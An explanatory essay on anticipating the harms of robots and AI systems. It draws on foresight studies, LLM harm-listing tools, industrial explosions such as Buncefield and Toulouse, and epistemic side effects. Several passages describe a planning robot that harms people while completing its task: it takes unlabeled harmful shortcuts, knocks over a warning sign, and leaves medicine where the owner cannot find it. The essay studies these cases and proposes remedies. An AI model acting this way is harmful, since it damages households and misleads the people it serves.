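People may foresee harm better when the accident is only seconds away. In the 2024 study *Bad Idea, Right?*, Parreira, Gowdru Lingaraju and colleagues showed online volunteers 30 videos of people and robots. Each video lasted about 10 seconds and stopped just before the outcome, for instance as somebody swinging from a rope approached a tree branch. The volunteers said whether the situation would end "well" or "poorly" and then watched the ending. Meanwhile, their webcams recorded their faces.

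The researchers wanted to know whether a robot could read a bystander's expression and stop in time. Faces were generally livelier when people expected a bad ending, and 12 of 17 facial movements differed significantly in intensity between people's good and bad expectations. But programs trained on recordings of 29 volunteers predicted their answers correctly only about 50 to 60 percent of the time. Always guessing "well" would have been right for about 53 percent of the frames in the training data. The results improved notably when the researchers left out people whose faces showed no reaction, but that left only 14 people.

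These figures measure how well people's expectations can be read from their faces, not how often those expectations were correct, because the researchers labeled each recording with the volunteer's prediction rather than the actual ending. They had deliberately included some surprisingly bad endings that a viewer could hardly have predicted.

The task also gave the volunteers a good deal of help. They knew from the question that something might go wrong. In pilot tests, people showed the full range of reactions only after seeing both good and bad endings, and some seemed to work out which answer the researchers expected. A volunteer who answered "poorly" did not have to say what would happen or how bad it would be.

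Still, an owner watching the box slide toward the table has far more cues than one filling in a form a week earlier. Parreira and colleagues cite earlier research in which people reacted before a robot's error if the error was easy to predict. A bystander's reaction could therefore serve as an advance label, given after the danger becomes visible but before the vase breaks. This would require someone to be in the room and awake, and the woman in South Korea was asleep. The robot would also have to be able to stop within a second or two.

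### Researchers and their own inventions

Even people who know how a new technology works may not consider its harms in advance. *The Case for Anticipating Undesirable Consequences of Computing Innovations Early, Often* (Pang, 2024) reports that computing researchers see the value of thinking ahead but usually consider harms in hindsight, for example when a publication requires an ethics statement or after an invention has raised concerns. By then it is often too late to change direction.

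The reasons he gives have little to do with imagination. Researchers are short of time, have no formal process to follow and have trouble finding people with other perspectives. They also consider the matter someone else's responsibility, such as an ethics board's, another academic field's or that of the company that will sell the product. Some professors rely on students who have had more training in ethics, while students rely on their professors' experience. Pang and his co-authors recommend that whole teams consider harms regularly, starting when they choose a research problem.

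This explains some failures of foresight differently from the experiments. The laboratory volunteers tried to make a complete list and could not, while many computing researchers apparently never make a list at all. Regular discussion would probably help the researchers, because even a poor list is better than none, but it would not show them what their list omits.

Diefenbach and colleagues reviewed 40 methods for such a discussion. About half belong to speculative design, in which people invent stories or prototypes of possible futures. Others assess a technology's effects on society, plan for several scenarios, or collect predictions from a crowd. Four of the 40 push people toward dystopian stories, much as a premortem makes them assume failure. The review compares the methods by features such as their intended users, how far ahead they look and the resources they need, but not by how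 many real harms they find.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out depending on whether an event happens. A higher price means that traders consider the event more likely, and anyone can later check the prices against the outcome. Somebody has to write a contract before anyone can trade it, so a market can show whether people judge a named harm correctly, but not whether they would have named it themselves.

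### Prompts from a language model

A language model can list many possible harms in seconds, which can help an owner who has run out of ideas. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that shows designers of AI applications news reports of related incidents, along with possible uses, affected people and harms suggested by a language model. In a study with 42 designers, those who had used the tool were better able to identify potential harms on their own afterwards. This is more useful than a longer list from the model because the designers could use that skill on their next project. But the study took place before anybody used the applications, so it could not show whether the harms they named would occur.

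A model has probably read about robot vacuum cleaners and pet mess, so it can warn the owner about harms that her household has never experienced. It can't rely on its reading in the same way for harms that nobody has recorded. Liu and colleagues found that language models judge actions better in hindsight, which suggests that they share some of people's weakness at foresight.

A fluent list of 50 harms could also make the owner less likely to notice a gap, because it looks even more complete than the shortened fault tree did. If the model leaves out a whole category, she may be no more likely to notice than the students were when the tree left out the ignition system. She could reduce the risk by writing her own list before she sees the model's.

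To test whether a model foresees harms, researchers could give it the description of a product released after the model's training data ends, save its list of predicted harms, and compare the list with incidents that users report over the next year or two. They would have to keep the model from searching the web, where it might find the incidents, and count its false alarms. A group of people should make a list from the same description, so that the researchers can see which real harms the model finds that people miss.

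## What advance labels miss when the environment is new

Suppose the robot's maker labels harms in a test flat and then sells the robot to 10,000 households. The labels cover only what the annotators saw in the test flat or imagined. Other homes have different objects, people and habits, so the robot will encounter situations that nobody labeled.

Experiments on this problem tend to be artificial. In the navigation test by Reddy and colleagues, for example, the researchers put a trap beside the corner where the agents started after training. Industrial accidents offer more realistic evidence. European law requires the operators of large chemical plants and fuel depots to write safety reports that describe possible major accidents. After an accident, investigators can compare the report with what happened.

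### Accidents that the safety reports left out

On September 21, 2001, ammonium nitrate waste exploded at a fertilizer plant in Toulouse, France, killing about 30 people. According to the French Ministry of Sustainable Development's *Explosion in the AZF fertilizer plant*, the plant's hazard studies, dating from 1982 to 2001, covered dozens of accident scenarios. But the analysts had disregarded a detonation of ammonium nitrate because past experience gave them no reason to expect one, so the emergency plan made no provision for it. Gyenes and Dechy (2016) point out in *Risk and safety management of ammonium nitrate fertilizers* that the safety report did not cover the store that exploded, because the regulations did not classify substandard ammonium nitrate as hazardous.

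On December 11, 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. The petrol broke into droplets as it fell and formed a cloud of vapor, which exploded. More than 40 people were hurt, and the fire burned for five days. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board, which supervised the official inquiry, reported in 2006 that planners had expected escaped petrol to burn as a pool, held in by the walls around the tanks. They had not thought a huge vapor cloud from a storage tank was credible enough to plan for. They had considered a vapor cloud where road tankers load, but judged it less dangerous to the neighborhood than a pool fire.

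In a 2012 doctoral thesis, Paltrinieri divides unforeseen accidents into "unknown unknowns", which have never happened or left no record, and "unknown knowns", which are on record but unknown to the analysts. Both explosions were unknown knowns. Petrol vapor clouds had exploded at least seven times between 1962 and 1999, five of them after somebody overfilled a tank or a ship. The thesis cites an estimate of one overfilling in every 3,300 filling operations, so a depot that fills one tank a day could expect an overfilling about every nine years. Ammonium nitrate explosions had killed hundreds of people between 1921 and 1947, but after the mid-1950s the industry went decades without a major one and came to believe it had solved the problem.

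The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, a later account by the British regulators, says the explosion was far more severe than anyone could reasonably have anticipated at the time. This is compatible with Paltrinieri's view, because planners could have learned from the records that a cloud might form and explode, but not how violent the explosion would be.

A standard procedure might not have revealed how these explosions could happen. Paltrinieri applied a European method that uses a site's equipment and substances to build diagrams linking the causes of possible accidents to their consequences. The diagrams did not properly describe either explosion, and Paltrinieri had to add the missing branches by hand. One missing branch for Buncefield was the falling petrol breaking into droplets, which made it evaporate much faster.

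Similar accidents still happened elsewhere after Buncefield. In October 2009, petrol vapor clouds exploded at depots in Puerto Rico and Jaipur, India, within a week of each other, and 11 people died in Jaipur. In 2013, ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertilizer company in West, Texas, where the only accident anyone had considered dangerous was an ammonia leak.

Paltrinieri, Øien and colleagues (2013) explain in *Atypical Accident Scenarios* that experienced safety analysts may overlook a scenario that specialists know well. They propose searching accident records and research as part of an ordinary hazard analysis and adding any significant findings to its diagrams. For a pipeline carrying carbon dioxide, this search turned up the possibility of a slow leak that spreads along the ground, which analysts who picture a jet of gas can miss. The robot's maker could search incident records in the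 same way. The search cannot find harms that nobody has recorded, so they also suggest monitoring warning signs, such as how few past events a safety review has considered.

Like the robot incidents, these accidents cannot show how often foresight succeeds. They happened at sites the operators had known for years, so a maker who has never seen a customer's flat can hardly expect to do better.

### Unfamiliar objects and habits

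In one of the 10,000 homes, a family spreads rice on a cloth on the floor to dry. Nobody labeled this because no one in the test flat did it. If the robot mistakes the cloth for a rug, the penalty for rugs happens to protect the rice. But if the annotators marked thin cloths as harmless, perhaps because a dust sheet lay on the test floor, the robot will push its box through the rice.

The gulls that stopped self-driving cars in Boston are a documented case of unfamiliar behavior. Saisubramanian and colleagues give another example, a self-driving car that yields to pedestrians and obeys traffic rules but drives through puddles without slowing down and splashes people on the pavement. A developer who tested the car only in dry weather would have little reason to think of puddles.

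### Things the robot cannot detect

Even if somebody in the family labels the rice, a robot whose state representation has no feature for food can only avoid that patch of floor, and the family may use a different patch tomorrow. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* lists a missing feature as one of six ways people leave harms out of a goal. Another is misunderstanding a term the planner's model does have. For example, somebody may ask the robot to avoid small objects without knowing how small an object must be to count.

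At Buncefield, the operators had foreseen that a tank might overfill and had fitted alarms. But around 3 a.m., the gauge on one tank stuck, and the control room display kept showing the same level while petrol flowed in at about 550 cubic meters an hour. All three of the gauge's alarms depended on its reading, so none could sound. Members of the public and waiting tanker drivers noticed the vapor cloud and alerted the staff. The investigation board later asked the industry to consider vapor detectors near tanks. A robot with a feature for food and a penalty for crossing it can fail in the same way if its floor sensor reads rice as crumbs.

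### Harmless steps that combine

Suppose the robot leaves one box in the bedroom doorway and, an hour later, another against the bedroom's balcony door. Either box alone leaves one way out, but together they trap anyone asleep in the room if a fire starts. An annotator who judges one action at a time could reasonably approve both. In the flat with 800 combinations of state and action, she would have to consider 319,600 pairs to rule out this kind of harm, and some harms involve more than two actions.

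The Toulouse explosion may be such a case. Legal experts concluded that chlorine compounds from another part of the plant had accidentally come into contact with ammonium nitrate waste. Gyenes and Dechy report that the company's investigators and the legal authorities' investigators still disagreed about the cause as of 2016.

The evidence from Buncefield is firmer. The tank had a backup switch that should have stopped the flow even with a stuck gauge. The switch needed a padlock to hold its lever in the working position, but the installers apparently thought the padlock was only for preventing tampering and left it off. The air was also still that night, which let the vapor cloud spread and thicken. The *Review of vapour cloud explosion incidents*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, finds that a high proportion of large vapor cloud explosions happen in little or no wind. When someone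 pressed the fire alarm, it started the firefighting water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud.

Nobody could be expected to foresee that whole sequence, but a rule that petrol must not leave the tank covers it. The investigation board made keeping petrol in the tank its main concern, because walls and drains built to hold liquid do little to stop vapor. Similarly, the owner could tell the robot that everyone in the bedroom must always have a way out, without thinking of the two boxes. The robot could follow that rule only if its state representation recorded where it had left the first box.

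### Slow and distant harm

Water from a wet box may seep between the owner's floorboards and stain the ceiling of the flat below, while the floor still looks fine. The annotator, who sees only the owner's flat, has no reason to mark anything. Waiting for the harm to occur might not help either, because the neighbor may notice the stain weeks later and blame a leaking pipe.

Firefighting at Buncefield caused harm of this kind. Crews used 786,000 liters of foam concentrate and 68 million liters of water. Fuel and foam chemicals ran into drains and soakaways that the site operators had not identified, then into the chalk below, a source of drinking water. About five years later, the COMAH Competent Authority reported that drinking water supplies had not been affected but that pollution remained possible in the long term. In June 2006, some 800,000 liters of the contaminated water stored since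 the fire accidentally entered a sewage works and then the River Colne.

Some of these harms came from measures that reduced a more obvious harm, and few people would say the crews should have let the depot burn. A label can still help in such a case, because a planner that knows about the chalk can look for a way to collect the water.

### Changes in what people know

A robot can also do harm without damaging anything. Suppose it finds the owner's heart medicine in the hall and puts it neatly in a bedroom cupboard. Nothing has broken, but she doesn't know where the medicine is. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, define an epistemic side effect as a change to what people or other agents know or believe that the agent's objective did not explicitly specify. They describe three types:

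- False beliefs. The agent may state something untrue, do something that observers misinterpret, or change the world without telling anyone, so that a belief that used to be true becomes false.
- Ignorance. The agent may move things to places that nobody knows about.
- Harmful true beliefs. The agent may reveal a surprise party. Or it may tell somebody that a shopping mall is open when he would have been safer staying at home because of a pandemic.

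At Buncefield, the control room supervisor relied on alarms, and the stuck gauge gave him no sign that the tank was about to overflow. The regulators write that the way the backup switch had been designed, installed and maintained "gave a false sense of security".

Klassen and colleagues point out that the reward functions in common use depend on the state of the surroundings and not on anybody's beliefs. They therefore change the robot's reward to include how well a person will do after the robot has finished. In their setting, the robot acts first and the person acts afterwards. At every step before the last, the robot receives α₁ · r, where r is its task reward. At the last step it receives

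r′ = α₁ · r + γ · α₂ · E[V(h, s)]

where s is the state the robot leaves behind and h is what the person has observed. V(h, s) is the total reward she can expect from then on. It depends on both because she chooses her actions by what she has seen, while their results depend on how things really are. E averages over the goals and habits the robot thinks she might have, γ is the discount factor, and α₁ and α₂ are weights. To stop the robot from rearranging the kitchen in an attempt to help her, the designers can cap the average at its value before the robot started.

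They tested this in a simulated kitchen where the robot cooks a meal and a person then uses the room. She cannot see inside closed cupboards and has not watched the robot. They compared their method with a robot that considered only its own task, and with one that considered her later reward but wrongly assumed she could see everything. The table gives the extra points she lost in each case.

| Situation | Robot considers only its task | Robot assumes she sees everything | Klassen and colleagues' method |
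|---|---|---|---|
| She wants dishes and will search both cupboards | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| She wants utensils and will search both cupboards | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| She wants dishes and will search only one cupboard | She cannot finish | 0 | 0 |
| The floor is wet, and a sign warns her | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A cupboard contains food that has expired | 8 | 8 | 0 |

In the first three cases, the robot that considered only its task left everything in the corner cupboard because that was quickest. If the person was equally likely to want dishes or utensils, she would lose 3.5 points on average. With the researchers' α₂ of 4.01, a robot that also considered her would count that loss as about 14 points, so it gave up 4 of its own points to put everything back where she expected it. This also helped the person who searched only one cupboard, although the robot did not know that anyone might do that.

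The wet floor case shows why considering the person's later reward is not enough. The robot that assumed she could see everything knocked over the warning sign, because someone who can see that the floor is wet doesn't need a sign. In the last case, the two comparison robots left the cupboard open, and she saw the food and ate it.

The researchers designed these situations to show the effect, and they wrote by hand the ways the person might behave. An earlier workshop paper by Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, suggests that the robot could instead sample goals she might have and simulate how she would pursue them. The method also penalizes a false belief only if it reduces what she can achieve, though people may mind being misled even when it doesn't limit what they can do.

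An annotator who watches a simulated delivery is likely to make the same mistake as the robot that assumed the resident could see everything. She sees the medicine go into the cupboard, so she knows where it is and sees no harm. To notice the problem, she would have to consider how the flat looks to someone who has just come home.

### Why a high share foreseen can leave a high risk

These misses matter more if the robot tends to choose routes with unlabeled harms. In an invented example, a flat has 100 possible routes, 20 of them harmful, and annotators have labeled 18 of the 20. They foresaw 90 percent of the harmful routes, a larger share than any of the hospital teams did. Of the 82 unlabeled routes, 2 are harmful, so a robot that chose one of the 82 at random would do harm about 2.4 percent of the time.

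But the robot takes the fastest route that has no penalty. Suppose both missed routes are among the five fastest unlabeled routes, and each of the five is equally likely to be the fastest. The robot then does harm in 2 of 5 cases, or 40 percent. Across 10,000 such homes, it would take a harmful route in about 4,000 instead of about 240. Labeling more of the slow harmful routes would make no difference. If a flat had 200 harmful routes and the annotators had labeled 198, they would have foreseen 99 percent of them, but the risk would still be 40 percent if the two missed routes were among the five fastest unlabeled routes.

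The harmful routes that the labels miss could cluster among the fast ones, because what makes a shortcut fast often also makes it harmful. A robot saves time by crossing a rug, opening a closed door or leaving things wherever it is. Once labels have ruled out the obvious shortcuts, the fastest remaining route may have a less obvious problem. In four of the five kitchen situations, the robot that considered only its own task did harm by saving a few steps, though the researchers had designed the situations to show this. Similarly, a planner that relies on a faulty simulator tends to settle on harmful routes.

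Several things would weaken the effect:

- Speed may have nothing to do with which harms people miss. The risk then falls back to 2.4 percent. It could fall further if annotators think hardest about the most direct routes, as an owner probably would.
- The planner could show someone its five favorite routes before the robot starts. If she has an even chance of noticing each of the two harms, the risk falls from 40 to 22.5 percent.
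- The robot could choose at random among the 20 fastest unlabeled routes, which would reduce the risk to 10 percent but make deliveries slower.
- A penalty for reducing what the robot can still do afterwards could rule out some harmful routes that nobody labeled.
- Somebody could label each harm after it happens. The robot would then move on to its next fastest route, and the average flat would suffer only half an accident in total before the robot found a harmless one.

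The last remedy requires someone to notice the harm. If the water stains a neighbor's ceiling, or the owner thinks she has misplaced her medicine, the robot will take the same route on every delivery.

### Which labels carry over

A label that refers to a position in the test flat is useless in any other flat. A label on a type of surface applies wherever the robot recognizes that surface, though its effect can change. In the test flat, a penalty of 5 points for each square of rug steers the robot onto the parquet. In a home with carpet in every room, the same penalty applies almost everywhere, so it gives the robot little reason to prefer one route over another. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that a side effect can be rare across all uses of a product but frequent for a few users, and soiling a carpet is an example.

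Labels on outcomes transfer better to a new flat, as long as the robot can predict the outcomes there. A broken vase is unwelcome nearly everywhere. The size of the penalty transfers less reliably, because it depends on how much the owner values the vase. The robot's maker could therefore supply a list of outcomes with default penalties and ask each household to correct the penalties.

Labels that mark an action as acceptable are probably the riskiest to reuse, because they depend on what was absent when they were given. Approval to push a box along a corridor may no longer hold if there is a crawling baby or a cable on the floor. Marking a rug as worth protecting requires knowing only that people dislike stains.

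In 1921, a chemical plant at Oppau, Germany, was using dynamite to loosen fertilizer that had caked in storage. According to Gyenes and Dechy, workers had done this more than 20,000 times without a large explosion. If nothing had changed, that record would have put the chance of a large explosion on the next blast below about 1 in 6,700, with 95 percent confidence. But the plant had introduced a new drying process, which left some of the fertilizer drier, less dense and richer in ammonium nitrate. On September 21, the fertilizer itself exploded, killing 507 people. A similar procedure had caused an accident at Kriewald two months earlier.

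Gyenes and Dechy recommend repeating the hazard analysis before any change to a process or a material. Moving the robot to a new home is such a change. The maker could keep the marks against harmful outcomes but treat earlier approvals as unknown, as Zhang and colleagues' planner treats any feature that nobody has discussed. The robot would then have to ask many more questions in its first days. The maker could reduce the number by having the robot ask only about the approvals that its preferred routes depend on, since only those could lead to harm.
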